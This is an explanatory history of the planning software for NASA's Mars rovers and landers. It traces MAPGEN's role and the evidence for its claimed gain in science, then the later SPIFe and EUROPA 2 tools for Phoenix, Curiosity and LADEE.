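The mission's controls on software changes kept many improvements out of MAPGEN, but the staff could still change how they used it. In the first months, a TAP worked out most of a sol's plan in the program. By 2009, planners outlined each sol in a spreadsheet beforehand and used MAPGEN mostly to fill in details and check the result.

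### From Mars time to weekdays

The team never intended to keep its early pace indefinitely. It began moving toward a more sustainable routine before the first three months were over, according to *From Prime to Extended Mission* (Mishkin and Laubach, 2006). As the daily process became faster, it needed fewer shifts, and the team could return to a version of Earth time. The scientists went home in the summer of 2004 and joined the planning by teleconference and shared software (Joswig and Shams, 2011, *Redefining tactical operations for MER using cloud computing*).

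A rover's day drifts all the way around the Earth clock in about 37 days, so regular working hours on Earth can't stay aligned with it. The team compromised by scheduling its shifts at reasonable hours, an arrangement that Matt Lenda, who planned Opportunity's activities, called "Modified Earth Time" in his blog post *On Mornings* (2011). The team planned one sol at a time as long as the rover's latest data arrived before work began. When the data would arrive too late, the team went into "restricted" planning and prepared several sols at once, without knowing how the previous plan had turned out. Another of Lenda's posts, *On Coffee Cups and Restricted Planning* (2011), describes restricted periods of up to three weeks, with at most three planning days between Monday and Friday.

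By 2009, according to Barrett and colleagues, each shift planned one to three sols and had ten hours to produce the commands. The rovers were on opposite sides of Mars, so one generally had a shift every weekday and the other on Monday, Wednesday and Friday. Friday's plan usually covered three sols so that the staff had weekends off.

Each shift needed people for six engineering positions. The team drew up the staff schedule by hand in a spreadsheet every two months, although software for such problems existed. By doing it by hand, they learned which positions needed more trainees, much as a TAP came to understand a plan by building it in pieces.

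Working on Earth time also slowed the rovers. After a drive or an arm movement, people had to see the result before they could safely plan the next one, so the team could plan only one drive per shift. In a three-sol plan, the rover drove once and used its instruments on the other sols. In Lenda's plot of Opportunity's progress toward Endeavour Crater for the blog series *100 Sols on Cape York* (2011), the rover's speed rose and fell almost exactly with the switches between normal and restricted planning. In November 2011, the team worked a Saturday because Friday's usual three-sol plan would have allowed only one drive when two or three were possible.

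The scientists had to get used to planning without the latest data. Bass and colleagues report that Opportunity's science team at first kept delaying its final choices in the hope that new data would arrive. As the arrival times drifted further from working hours, waiting became impossible, and the scientists began to prepare more generic plans that covered several sols and depended less on the rover's exact surroundings. Similar plans were also easier to start from a template.

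### A first outline in a spreadsheet

The template was an Excel spreadsheet, and the team called the result a skeleton plan. It divided a sol into broad blocks, such as "AM Science" and "Remote Sensing", without listing individual observations. According to Barrett and colleagues, a planner prepared one for each sol on the day before the shift:

1. Copy in the communication times, the direction the rover would probably be facing and the predicted solar energy.
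2. Use the long-term planners' recommendation for the sol, such as "perform remote science", to choose which lines of the template apply.
3. Check the formulas for the start, end and duration of each block.
4. Lengthen or shorten the blocks until the spreadsheet shows an acceptable gain or loss of energy over the sol.

If the spreadsheet shows that the battery will lose too much charge, the planner can cut half an hour of remote sensing and see the new estimate at once, without deciding which pictures the rover will take in the remaining time.

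The skeleton also gave the long-term planners an estimate of how much data the rover could send, which they used to recommend a limit on new data. At the start of the shift, the scientists received this limit and the skeleton's time windows, and chose observations to fit them. If an important observation needed a longer window, the planner tried the change in the spreadsheet and accepted it if there was enough power.

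Unlike in the first months, the scientists now learned about the main limits before making their requests, so the TAP presumably had fewer observations to cut.

MAPGEN's energy calculations were more detailed, but the detail was little help this early in the day. Barrett and colleagues explain that the planner at this stage cared only about when the rover would be awake and how much power it would use, and that working in the full activity planner took unnecessary time. MAPGEN broke specific activities down into their parts, but the scientists had not yet chosen the activities. Barrett and colleagues concluded that a tool's interface should be as simple as the task allows.

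The team could not have made the template before the landings, because they needed months of operations to learn which blocks most plans contained and when those blocks usually fell relative to the communication windows. The spreadsheet's formulas were simple, and much of its value came from what the staff had learned about a typical sol.

A skeleton often took less than 15 minutes to make. With the skeletons ready, activity planning for up to three sols often took less than 45 minutes, compared with up to four hours for a single sol at the start of the mission.

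### Inspecting the plan in MAPGEN

Once the scientists had chosen their observations, someone entered the timing constraints in the Constraint Editor. These now usually required only that the observations occur in a set order within their windows. The software did this almost automatically, and a person checked for occasional errors left over from the earlier steps.

This left MAPGEN's automated planner with much less to decide. Ten observations that cannot overlap can be arranged in more than 3.6 million orders, but only one order is possible if the constraints require each observation to follow a particular other one in a chain. The planner would then rarely have needed its methods for choosing an order and backtracking from a bad choice.

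MAPGEN still broke the observations into their parts, worked out when the rover's computer had to be on and added the heating. The TAP corrected any wrong settings in the engineering activities and examined the simulated energy use. According to Barrett and colleagues, the skeleton was usually accurate enough to make this "a simple plan inspection process". They reported that entering constraints and planning activities together took about half an hour.

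If the battery ran too low, the TAP deleted or shortened an observation and slid the later ones forward to fill the gap. The chain of constraints made this easy. For example, if the TAP cut ten minutes from a panorama that was followed by a spectrometer reading and a sky picture, the other two could each start ten minutes earlier in the same order.

Moving the spectrometer reading to the next sol was much more work. Someone would have to remove its links to the panorama and the sky picture, replace its time window, and break into the second sol's chain to make room for it. The second sol might then need too much energy and require cuts of its own. Staff rarely asked for such moves because of this work. The constraints that saved time on most days therefore also discouraged people from reconsidering how they had divided the work between sols.

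Some days still required much more than inspection. *My first day roving on Mars* describes a shift in August 2013 that was supposed to be easy, with a short drive toward a rock and some pictures looking back. Opportunity's battery started the sol at only 80 percent because of two long measurements the day before, and the planners found that a drive of a couple of meters would drain it dangerously low. They added a morning nap to let the solar panels charge the battery, but that wasn't enough. After several more revisions, the plan ended up 0.1 amp-hour above the limit, and the shift finished two hours later than usual. The post does not name the planning program, so it is better evidence about the planners' work than about MAPGEN.

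Difficult rover movements could also hold up the plan. In August 2011, Opportunity's arm planners asked to delay the approval meeting until 1 p.m. because the scientists had chosen targets that were hard to reach. Lenda, who describes the day in *A Week In the Life, bSols 2694-2696*, had noticed that such a late meeting usually meant a long day, typically because something had gone wrong, such as a script breaking. This time, the team had planned the delay and used it to prepare. The meeting took only 15 minutes, and the commands were ready earlier than the day before.

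### Adding what the model left out

MAPGEN produced a schedule of activities, but the rover needed command sequences, including some housekeeping commands that MAPGEN did not model. Engineers loaded the schedule into another Excel spreadsheet and marked where the housekeeping commands should go. A translation program used the annotated schedule to write the master and submaster sequences, which started the sequences for individual activities at the right times.

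This arrangement became more useful as the rovers aged. After a heater's switch stuck on, for example, the team changed Opportunity's nighttime routine to shut down nonessential systems, which also turned off the heater, according to Popular Science's *How NASA kept its Mars rovers alive long past their expiration dates*. Barrett and colleagues do not list individual annotations, but they say new workarounds brought new commands, which the team added through new annotations and updated scripts.

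With annotations, engineers could adapt the commands without changing the planner. Continuing to change MAPGEN's model would probably have been slower, since EUROPA and APGEN each had a separate model to update.

But EUROPA could not check the timing of a command that an engineer added after planning, and APGEN could not include it in the energy estimate. Later steps gave some protection, because staff inspected the sequences and simulated the complete set to look for timing errors and flight rule violations before sending anything to the rover. However, the activity plan in MAPGEN no longer fully described what the rover would do, and people had to know what was missing.

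### How much time did MAPGEN save?

MAPGEN was already in use when activity planning took up to four hours per sol, so its introduction can't explain the later improvement. Planning with MAPGEN had taken only half an hour in the contest before the landings, but the contest may have covered less of the work, and TAPs had to deal with late requests and unfamiliar rovers during the mission.

Barrett and colleagues credit the skeleton plans with speeding up activity planning and call them one of the larger improvements to the daily process. Their figures probably overstate the gain, because they compare the maximum planning time at the start of the mission with a time that planners often achieved later. The 45 minutes also exclude the time spent making the skeletons. Three skeletons at 15 minutes each would bring the total to an hour and a half for three sols, or half an hour per sol. That is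 still much less than four hours, but planners moved part of the work to the day before rather than eliminating it.

Changes outside activity planning saved even more time. Mishkin and Laubach report that the average time for the whole process, from new data to finished commands, fell from about 18 hours to about 11. Bass and colleagues report a larger drop, from 19 hours to an average of eight by the start of the extended mission. The two groups may have measured different periods or counted different steps. Even if the time for activity planning had already fallen from four hours to 45 minutes by then, that would explain only about three and a quarter of the seven to eleven hours saved.

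Both papers credit better software and more experienced staff, and Mishkin and Laubach also credit reusable command sequences. The mission archived every observation sequence that had run on Mars, so by 2009 engineers could often make a few changes to an old sequence instead of writing a new one. None of these sources separates MAPGEN's effect from the effects of these other factors. They also share several authors, all of whom knew the mission closely, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent observers would be.

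Experience, much of it built into the skeletons and reusable sequences, probably accounted for most of the time saved after the first months. MAPGEN probably helped by making the detailed work manageable from the start. A skeleton plan did not show when the camera heaters had to come on or whether two low-level activities conflicted, and without MAPGEN, someone would have had to work this out for hundreds of activities. Nobody tested the spreadsheet without MAPGEN, so how long that would have taken is unknown.

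### Was MAPGEN still in use at the end?

Opportunity last communicated with Earth on June 10, 2018, during a dust storm. Boyle (2019), in *After a 15-year odyssey, NASA loses its trailblazing Opportunity*, reports that the rover received its final command that afternoon, to photograph the sun and send back data on its condition. Engineers kept trying to contact the rover until February 12, 2019.

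It is unclear whether the team still used MAPGEN for Opportunity's last plans. Barrett and colleagues show that it was part of the daily process in 2009. The job of Tactical Activity Planner still existed in 2011 and 2013, but neither Lenda's account of those planning shifts nor *My first day roving on Mars* identifies the program used to make the plans.

The mission had good reasons to keep MAPGEN. The staff knew it, the scripts for writing sequences relied on its schedules, and by 2006 the operations team and its budget had shrunk. But the mission replaced parts of its software when there was a practical benefit. By 2011, for example, it was moving the scientists' planning system to the cloud, because the team used its dedicated servers heavily for only about eight hours every two days. MAPGEN may therefore have lasted until 2018, but its use is certain only up to 2009.

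## Did MAPGEN get more science out of the rovers?

The main claim made for MAPGEN is that it increased the rovers' science return by 20 to 40 percent. Its developers report that scientists and mission managers estimated this increase relative to the manual approach used on Mars Pathfinder. The estimate may be roughly right, but it is based on opinion, and nobody seems to have measured the increase.

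### Where the figure came from

The earliest known version is in a NASA Ames press release that SpaceNews and SpaceDaily published. SpaceDaily's copy is dated April 27, 2004, when Opportunity had been on Mars for about 90 sols. In the release, Rajan and his team report that mission personnel estimated the increase due to MAPGEN at 20 to 40 percent, so the figure was second-hand from the start. The release contains no information about who made the estimate, how many people agreed or how they arrived at it.

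It is also unclear what they were estimating. If a TAP replaces one two-hour measurement with six ten-minute pictures, the plan has more observations but uses the instruments for half as long. Scientists would disagree about whether it contains more science.

Ames stood to benefit from a high figure, since NASA was considering MAPGEN for missions in 2005, 2007 and 2009, according to the same release.

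The developers were cautious in their later papers. In their demonstration paper, Ai-Chang and colleagues wrote that the tool let engineers build more complex plans that achieved more science in less time, but they gave no number. The 2005 workshop paper by Bresina and colleagues, which is mostly about MAPGEN's shortcomings, doesn't repeat the range, and neither does the abstract of the 2007 review by Bresina and Morris. The range does reappear elsewhere with Pathfinder as the baseline, but it is still an estimate by people on the mission and adds no new evidence.

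### Compared with what?

The press release attributes the increase to MAPGEN itself, which suggests a comparison with the same two rovers planned without it. The developers' version uses Pathfinder as the baseline, a mission with a different rover, a smaller team and far fewer instruments. A direct comparison of the two missions' results would surely have shown a difference much larger than 40 percent, mostly for reasons unrelated to planning software. The estimate makes more sense as a guess about what Spirit and Opportunity would have achieved if people had planned for them the way they did for Pathfinder's rover, Sojourner.

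That guess depends on what the team would have done when manual planning took too long. In the one contest held before the landings, the manual method took three and a half hours longer than MAPGEN. In the first months of the mission, the process from new data to finished commands took about 18 of the 19.5 hours available, so an extra three and a half hours would have made the commands two hours late. The team could have made simpler plans, which might have lost a few observations per sol, or commanded each rover every other sol, which would have lost far more.

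JPL already had a rover prototype of its own automated planner, ASPEN, which was another alternative to MAPGEN besides manual planning. If the mission would have used ASPEN instead, the relevant measure is MAPGEN's advantage over ASPEN, which could have been small or even negative. Nobody appears to have tested the two side by side on the rovers' plans.

### The hardest sols

The only scientist quoted by name who gave a figure is Larry Soderblom of the U.S. Geological Survey, who had been involved in about a dozen NASA missions, including Sojourner's. He told NASA Ames that no human could pack a plan so tightly and still satisfy all the flight rules, and that planning by hand might have lost 30 or even 50 percent of the mission when the plans were complicated. His account is better evidence than the press release because he had seen both missions, but it is still an impression, and it appeared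 in a magazine published by the organization that built most of MAPGEN.

The magazine summarized this as up to 50 percent more science on the most difficult days, which is not quite what Soderblom said. If planning by hand would have lost half the science, MAPGEN doubled it, an increase of 100 percent. A loss of 30 percent corresponds to an increase of about 43 percent. The 20 to 40 percent increase in the press release means the rovers would have lost about 17 to 29 percent of their science without MAPGEN.

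The two estimates can be compared by asking how many sols would have to be hard. Assume that every sol is worth the same with MAPGEN, and that MAPGEN made no difference on easy sols:

| Loss on a hard sol without MAPGEN | Share of hard sols needed for a 20% overall increase | Share needed for a 40% increase |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 56% | 95% |
| 50% | 33% | 57% |

The low end of the range fits fairly easily with Soderblom's account. The high end would fit only if most sols were complicated or MAPGEN also helped a good deal on ordinary ones. Perhaps most sols were complicated in the first months, when the rover was unfamiliar and a plan had more than a hundred daily constraints. That is harder to believe of later years, when planners first outlined each sol in a spreadsheet.

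MAPGEN may also have added science when late data showed that a finished plan was unsafe or that the rover could not carry it out. Bresina, who used MAPGEN daily for the first six months, said that with MAPGEN the team could redesign the plan in time to send it, but with manual planning it would have had to cancel the next day's science.

This is the most concrete benefit anyone reported, and it fits how MAPGEN handled late changes. But to produce a 20 percent increase by themselves, these rescues would have had to save 15 of a rover's first 90 sols, and a 40 percent increase would have required about 26. Bresina gave no count and spoke only of "some instances", so the rescues probably explain a minor part of any increase that large. A cancelled sol would not have been a total loss either, because the battery could have charged for the next one.

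Jeff Norris of JPL, who also used MAPGEN to build daily plans, valued its checking most. "It was a relief to know that it was watching," Norris told the magazine. Norris led the software team for SAP, the scientists' own tool, so the praise came from outside the group at Ames. The comment is evidence that MAPGEN reduced worry and perhaps errors, which may or may not have led to more observations.

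### Plans, failures and costs

According to Aghevli and colleagues, the mission's planning tools had produced nearly two thousand plans by 2006. The two rovers had been on Mars for over two years, so this is roughly one plan per rover per sol. The number covers SAP and the Constraint Editor as well as MAPGEN, since every plan passed through all three. It shows that people could depend on the tools day after day, but it doesn't measure how much science the plans contained. A team working by hand might also have made a plan for every sol, with less science in it.

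The rover project at JPL paid to keep using MAPGEN after the planned mission ended. A NASA technology program had funded its development, so this was the first time the mission had to decide whether MAPGEN was worth paying for. That decision is more persuasive evidence of MAPGEN's value than the four NASA awards listed in the announcement of Rajan's 2004 talk. But by then the staff knew how to use MAPGEN, and other software relied on its output, so dropping it would also have been expensive.

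The clearest recorded failure came before the landings, at the September 2003 rehearsal, when the team could not produce a plan within half an hour. No account by the developers, the operations staff or the observers from Ames reports that MAPGEN caused a lost sol or damaged a rover. This is some reassurance, but none of these accounts is an incident log. JPL's *Mars Software Honored by NASA* reports over 350 Martian days of operations with SAP without a critical failure. The published accounts of MAPGEN contain no similar statement.

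Some failures would have been hard to notice. If MAPGEN wrongly sent an observation back to the hopper, the plan was still valid but had one fewer observation, so nobody had a reason to investigate.

Developing MAPGEN cost $3.25 million, and the two rovers cost $800 million. If the science was worth what the rovers cost, MAPGEN had to increase it by only about 0.4 percent to pay for itself. By Ames's own estimate of $4.4 million per lost day, saving a single sol on one rover would have been enough. The true cost was higher, because the $3.25 million leaves out the earlier work on APGEN and EUROPA, and apparently also the training and the developers' time on shift during the mission. Even if these tripled the cost, MAPGEN would have had to increase the science by only a little more than 1 percent. It could therefore have been an excellent investment even if the 20 to 40 percent estimate was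 far too high.

### What other space planners reported

Other planning systems came with similar claims. Chien, Johnston and colleagues (2012), in *A Generalized Timeline Representation, Services, and Interface for Automating Space Mission Operations*, listed the benefits reported for more than a dozen of them. These are some of the entries:

| System | Mission | Reported benefit |
|---|---|---|
| SPIKE | Hubble Space Telescope | Over 30% better use of observations |
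| DCAPS | DATA-CHASER, a Space Shuttle payload | 40% more science; 80% less work generating commands |
| ASPEN | Modified Antarctic Mapping Mission | One-sixth of the planning effort |
| ASPEN | Earth Observing One, an imaging satellite | Over $1 million a year saved; 30% more observations a week after a later upgrade |
| ASPEN | Orbital Express | 26% higher productivity; 35% fewer planning errors |
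| MEXAR2 | Mars Express | 50% less work planning data transmission |
| MAPGEN | Spirit and Opportunity | None given |

The list gives no figure for MAPGEN or for several other systems, so little can be inferred from the omission. It is still a little surprising, because co-author Jeremy Frank had helped develop the theory behind EUROPA.

Most of the other claims concern things a mission can count from its records, such as money, planning errors and observations per week. Some also compare the same spacecraft before and after a change. On Earth Observing One, for example, ground station problems used to interrupt work for five days, and with ASPEN the interruption fell to between six and eight hours. The rover team used MAPGEN from Spirit's first surface plan, so there was no earlier period of manual planning to compare it with.

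The list does not explain how each figure was obtained, and the 40 percent for DATA-CHASER is as vague as the MAPGEN claim about what counts as science. Many of the figures come from the systems' developers, several of whom wrote the survey. MAPGEN's range looks typical, but that is only weak support for it, because developers are more likely to publish a gain of 30 percent than a gain of zero.

### How someone could have measured it

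The simplest test would have been shadow planning, in which a second planner works on the same sol's requests under the same deadline, but the team never sends the result to the rover. To isolate the automated planner, the test would need three versions:

1. APGEN alone, with the planner checking and repairing the plan by hand.
2. MAPGEN with its constraint enforcement, but with the TAP placing every activity.
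3. The full program, including automated planning.

Comparing the first two would show the value of enforcing constraints, and comparing the last two would show what the automated planner added. The distinction matters because TAPs rarely asked for a whole plan at once, so much of MAPGEN's benefit may have come from keeping the constraints satisfied while people made the decisions.

The planners would have to rotate between versions, since otherwise the test might only show who the best planner was. Scientists could rate the finished plans without knowing how each was made. On some sols, the organizers could announce a change two hours before the deadline and count how many plans were still usable, which would test Bresina's account directly.

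Comparing two versions need not have taken long. Suppose one beats the other by 20 percent on average, but the difference varies from sol to sol with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points. After 25 sols, the standard error of the average would be 25/√25, or 5 percentage points, which is small enough to distinguish a 20 percent improvement from no improvement or a 40 percent one.

A comparison like this could have been tried before the landings. Backes, Norris and colleagues, in *The Science Activity Planner for the Mars Exploration Rover Mission*, describe a ten-day field test in August 2002, in which the team used SAP to view data from a test rover in the Arizona desert and plan its activities. A few extra planners could have worked on the same requests by hand. A comparison would also have been possible after the landings, because the mission kept its plans. Aghevli and colleagues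 ran the next version of EUROPA on archived rover plans to test an automatically generated model. But a fair comparison would also require the requests left out of those plans.

Shadow planning would still miss the effect of planning speed on what scientists requested. They asked for as much as they did partly because they expected the TAP to fit it in, and with slower planning they might have asked for less. To measure this effect, the mission would have had to plan for one of its two rovers by hand for several weeks. A manager who believed even the low end of the estimate would have expected to lose a sixth of that rover's science.

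## What did the tools for Phoenix and Curiosity change?

Nobody had measured how much MAPGEN improved the rovers' plans, but its users had clear complaints. It moved activities without explanation and blocked changes that planners wanted to try, and a plan that had passed from one tool to the next could not easily go back. Ames and JPL designed their next tools to address these complaints. The new tools kept the constraint reasoning but could change a plan only when someone asked them to.

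The developers built the tools on Ensemble, a shared platform that let different teams write parts of a single application. All the parts used the same copy of the plan, so a planner could switch between choosing targets in images and arranging the timeline. SPIFe provided the timeline and the other planning screens. EUROPA 2, a new version of the framework behind MAPGEN, did the constraint reasoning. The Ames specialists who had observed the rover teams first prototyped the interface and collected users' reactions. According to Aghevli and colleagues, this helped the developers fit the technology to a good planning process instead of the other way around.

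### The planner as adviser

In SPIFe, the user had essentially complete control of the timeline. After each edit, SPIFe used EUROPA 2 to check the plan, listed any violations and tried to explain their causes, but it left the activities where the user had put them.

A user could select "Fix Violations", and EUROPA 2 then calculated new times for activities. It could remove an activity from the schedule if it found no other way to repair the violation. SPIFe marked each activity that had moved and showed the change, and the user could undo the whole repair. By 2011, SPIFe also offered a menu of common fixes for simple problems, as Aghevli and colleagues describe in their later paper on the tool.

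Suppose a rover is scheduled to take close-up pictures of a rock with its arm from 10:00 to 11:00 and start a 90-minute drive at 11:30. The pictures have to come before the drive because the rock will be out of reach afterward. The drive has to end by 14:00 so that the rover can photograph its new surroundings before a relay session. A scientist now asks to move the close-ups to 12:15, when the light will be better.

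If the TAP drags the close-ups right to 11:00 in MAPGEN, the software moves the drive to 12:00 to keep it after them. But the drive can't start later than 12:30, so the close-ups can't move past 11:30. A super-move does not help, because the scientists, not the planning software, set the order of the two activities. To see the plan with the close-ups at 12:15, somebody has to change a constraint first.

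In SPIFe, the planner drops the close-ups at 12:15 and they stay there, even though they overlap the drive. The Plan Advisor reports that they no longer finish before the drive starts. The planner can leave the conflict in place while the team discusses it, or select "Fix Violations". EUROPA 2 then finds times that satisfy every constraint, such as 10:30 for the close-ups. That plan is valid but not what the scientist wanted, so the planner undoes it.

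Somebody then points out that a later relay session would work, so the team extends the drive's deadline to 15:00. EUROPA 2 can now leave the close-ups at 12:15 and move the drive to 13:15. SPIFe marks the drive as moved by an hour and 45 minutes.

A TAP with MAPGEN could have reached the same plan by changing the deadline first. SPIFe let people see the conflict before they decided which requirement to give up, but it relied more on the planner's attention. MAPGEN would have kept the overlap out of the plan, whereas a SPIFe user who ignored the warning could take the plan to the approval meeting with the overlap still in it.

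Planners could still choose to have SPIFe prevent edits that would create violations. Marquez, Ludowise and colleagues describe this optional mode, the constrained move, in *Evolving from Planning and Scheduling to Real-Time Operations Support*. They also write that SPIFe was not a highly automated planning system, meaning one that produces a schedule by itself. This was a big change from MAPGEN, which had a "plan all" command.

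### Rules that people could switch off

EUROPA 2 distinguished the timing constraints that people added to a plan from the flight rules in its model of the spacecraft. An application could turn flight rules off or switch their enforcement between active and passive.

Turning off a rule makes sense when the rule is wrong and no one has corrected it yet. For example, if engineers learn that a camera needs only ten minutes to warm up in summer, a rule that requires thirty will produce a false warning for every picture. Passive enforcement is safer for a single approved exception to a correct rule.

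The developers also wanted fewer errors in the rules, and they had two ways to avoid the mismatches between MAPGEN's handwritten model and the mission's activity dictionary.

The simpler way was to plan without a model of the spacecraft. EUROPA 2 treated each activity as little more than a name with a start and an end. It could still check the timing constraints between activities, calculate how far an activity could move and suggest ways to resolve a conflict. But it could not detect that two activities both needed the arm, so it could schedule them at the same time unless somebody entered a constraint to keep them apart.

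The alternative was to generate the model from the dictionary. The old dictionary had left out what each activity required and what it changed, so the team designed a small language for recording both. A program could turn these entries into a EUROPA 2 model. For example, if the entry for driving said that the arm must be folded away, the model would rule out a drive placed right after the rover extended its arm. When engineers changed the dictionary, they could generate the model again instead of asking an expert to rewrite it.

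A generated model contained redundancies that an expert would have removed, so the planner had to do unnecessary work. Even so, Aghevli and colleagues report that EUROPA 2 responded significantly faster with the generated model of Spirit and Opportunity than the old EUROPA had with the handwritten one. This suggests that speed was no longer a good reason to write models by hand, though it doesn't show that generated models were efficient, because the planner had changed too. A missing or mistaken dictionary entry would still produce a bad rule, but the mission's other tools could use the same entry, and people would have to correct it in only one place.

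### Why Phoenix first left the planner out

In the Remote Agent experiment of 1999, the planner was the central program and called on the spacecraft's other software for specialized calculations. The Ensemble team reversed this arrangement. The mission's application became the central program and called on EUROPA 2 to determine, for example, which constraints a plan violated or how early an activity could start. A mission could therefore add the planner late or remove it, and Aghevli and colleagues thought this made it much easier to get the planner approved.

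The Phoenix lander was the first test of that idea. Phoenix, which could not drive, landed in the far north of Mars in 2008 to scoop up soil and frost and analyze them on board. Its planning tool, the Phoenix Science Interface (PSI), combined SPIFe with Maestro, JPL's newer program for browsing images and choosing targets.

The original design for PSI did not include EUROPA 2. Aghevli and colleagues give three reasons: the mission's tight budget and schedule, the perceived risk of automated planning, and its overlap with APCore, a JPL program that also validated plans. The worry about risk is surprising because Spirit and Opportunity had depended on MAPGEN since 2004. But Phoenix already had another way to check its plans, so even a small risk may have seemed unnecessary.

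The team was developing EUROPA 2 for Curiosity anyway, so they could demonstrate it in PSI at little extra cost, and the Phoenix mission eventually accepted it. EUROPA 2 ran without a model of the lander and mainly found and repaired violations of timing constraints. APCore modeled how the lander collected and transmitted data, and another JPL program modeled power and temperature.

The developers also found an unplanned use for EUROPA 2. Scientists kept a to-do list in PSI of activities they might propose, and EUROPA 2 could calculate the earliest time each one would fit into the plan.

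After Phoenix landed on May 25, 2008, NASA reported an example from operations. The robotic arm team asked for an observation, and the science planner added it, positioned it and checked its resource use within seconds. Later, the planner used the predicted temperatures to schedule it for a time when the instrument would have warmed up and stabilized. On Spirit and Opportunity, a new request at this stage might have had to start again in an earlier tool.

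This is a single example from a news item about the developers' own work, and it does not mention automated repair. A person chose the time, and the software supplied the information for the choice. It is also unclear how often Phoenix's planners asked EUROPA 2 to fix a plan. *Mars 2020 Simple Planner* (Hazelrig, Biehl and colleagues, 2025), a JPL talk on the history of these tools, mentions only APGEN's scheduler for Phoenix. The accounts are compatible, because PSI could connect to several planning programs, but they do not show which program did most of the planning.

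### What Curiosity's planners did with MSLICE

Curiosity, a rover the size of a car, landed in August 2012 with a drill, a rock-vaporizing laser and two laboratories inside its body. It gets its power from the heat of decaying plutonium rather than sunlight. But its generator produced only about 110 watts at the start of the mission, so planners still had to let the rover sleep to recharge its batteries.

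Curiosity's planning tool, MSLICE (short for Mars Science Laboratory InterfaCE), was another application that combined versions of SPIFe and Maestro. According to *MSLICE Science Activity Planner for the Mars Science Laboratory Mission*, scientists and engineers used it to search the mission's data, view the rover's route on images from orbit, and develop, model and validate the rover's activities.

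In 2006, the developers expected Curiosity to use EUROPA 2 much more than Phoenix would. They had delivered a prototype and wanted EUROPA 2 to find and repair flight rule violations and to work out when the rover should be awake. The planned automation was close to MAPGEN's, except that a person would have to request each repair.

Accounts from operations describe a more modest role for MSLICE's constraint-based features. Hazelrig and colleagues said in March 2025 that planners still used them "occasionally", to convey their intent and to influence some of the command sequences. They gave no numbers, but "occasionally" suggests that the features did not build or repair the plan every day.

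The mission's planning process also left most of these decisions to people. In *Productivity Challenges for Mars Rover Operations*, Gaines, Doran and colleagues (2016) explain that one team looked about a week ahead and prepared a skeleton plan for each sol, with the sol's main objectives, communication windows and limits on energy, time and data. Groups of scientists and engineers then prepared their own pieces, and a Science Planner merged these with the skeleton. If the result exceeded the limits, the team met and decided what to shorten or drop.

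Spirit and Opportunity's staff had made skeleton plans in a spreadsheet. Making them became a formal stage with its own team. This may help explain why automated scheduling was used so little, since skeleton plans had already left MAPGEN's planner with much less to decide.

LADEE, a lunar mission, made fuller use of the adviser design. NASA launched it in September 2013, and it studied the Moon's thin atmosphere and dust from orbit until April 2014. In *Activity Planning for a Lunar Orbital Mission*, Bresina describes the mission's planning tool, LASS, which combined SPIFe with a reasoning program called Dynamic Europa. When a plan contained violations, Dynamic Europa recommended new times, and the planner could accept all or some of them. It handled large plans, including one that covered 104 hours and had 1,486 activities and 551 user-entered constraints. LASS also derived its flight rules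 automatically from an activity dictionary, as the Ensemble team had hoped to do for Curiosity. Bresina, who led the mission's tactical planning, estimated that the planning would have taken at least twice as long without LASS's automatic updates for changes in the predicted orbit.

Bresina adds that LASS was the only Ensemble tool that used Dynamic Europa for mixed-initiative planning. MSLICE could still have used a different version of EUROPA, so that statement does not establish what Curiosity's planners had available. But together with the 2025 talk, it suggests that automated repair never became a regular part of their work.

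### Where Curiosity's sols went

If planners had been struggling to fit everything in, Curiosity should have been using nearly all its time and energy. Gaines and colleagues found that it often wasn't. They went through the plans, reports and rover data from three science campaigns in 2014 and 2015, 67 sols in all, and interviewed 13 members of the operations team. At Pahrump Hills and Marias Pass, the rover surveyed an area, while on Artist's Drive it mostly traveled. They sorted the sols by how much each one contributed to its campaign:

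| Type of sol | Pahrump Hills | Artist's Drive | Marias Pass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress on the campaign | 6 | 9 | 10 | 25 |
| Progress, as part of a plan for several sols | 2 | 4 | 4 | 10 |
| Extra drives needed | 2 | 6 | 5 | 13 |
| After a drive, without the data to continue | 5 | 4 | 3 | 12 |
| Campaign work postponed | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Little activity, for lack of planning time | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
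| **Total** | **19** | **24** | **24** | **67** |

On 32 of the 67 sols (48 percent), the rover made little progress on the campaign, though it usually did something else useful then, such as monitoring the weather.

Extra drives make up the largest group. Of the 27 drives in the study, nine were limited because the terrain hid part of the route from the rover's cameras. Three ended early, and one left the rover too unstable for its planned arm work.

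The next largest group comes from plans that covered several sols. As on Spirit and Opportunity, the team made these for weekends and during restricted periods. After a drive in such a plan, planners had no pictures of the rover's new surroundings to choose the next sol's targets from. *A Case Study of Productivity Challenges in Mars Science Laboratory Operations* (Gaines, Doran and colleagues, 2017) reports that 41 percent of the mission's sols were restricted.

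Three of the four postponements happened because the campaign's plans interfered with observations of a comet passing close to Mars. On the fourth occasion, the rover had to repeat a measurement.

A better timeline editor would not have let the rover see over a ridge or returned its pictures sooner. Only the last group, three of the 32 sols, resulted directly from a lack of planning time. Software might also have revealed the conflict with the comet observations earlier, but the study contains no such finding.

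The share of productive sols is also an incomplete measure. Pahrump Hills had the lowest share, at 42 percent, yet staff generally found it the most satisfying of the three campaigns. Gaines and colleagues attribute this partly to a good long-term plan, which let the team see steady progress, and partly to the decision to survey the whole area before choosing rocks for closer study.

### The hours nobody used

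Planning had a larger effect on how much the rover did each sol. In single-sol plans, the team scheduled an average of 635 minutes on the rover's main computer. The average per sol was 12 percent lower in two-sol plans and 15 percent lower in three-sol plans. Gaines and colleagues think this was probably because people did not have time to develop and check enough commands to fill several sols.

They estimate that the rover had enough unused energy and idle time awake for another 72 hours of campaign work at Pahrump Hills, 62 on Artist's Drive and 70 at Marias Pass. This comes to 204 hours over 67 sols, or about three hours per sol. The estimate doesn't account for whether the scientists could have found that much worthwhile work for the rover in time.

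Much of the idle time came from caution. Planners could not predict exactly how long a drive or a set of pictures would take, so they added a margin to each block of activities. A cleanup period followed the margin, during which the rover stopped anything still running. If everything finished early, the rover still waited. A planning tool on Earth could not recover this time, because nobody knew in advance which blocks would finish early. One suggestion from the interviews was to let the rover add activities itself when it had resources to spare.

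The study is limited as evidence about MSLICE because it did not compare the tool with any other and left out drilling campaigns, which need more coordination. The mission's reports also did not record every activity that planners considered, so experienced staff may have ruled out many ideas that the reports don't show. And Gaines and colleagues were looking for problems that new technology could solve, which gave them a reason to emphasize unused capacity. But they worked through the mission's own records sol by sol, which makes their study much stronger evidence than the estimate of MAPGEN's benefits.

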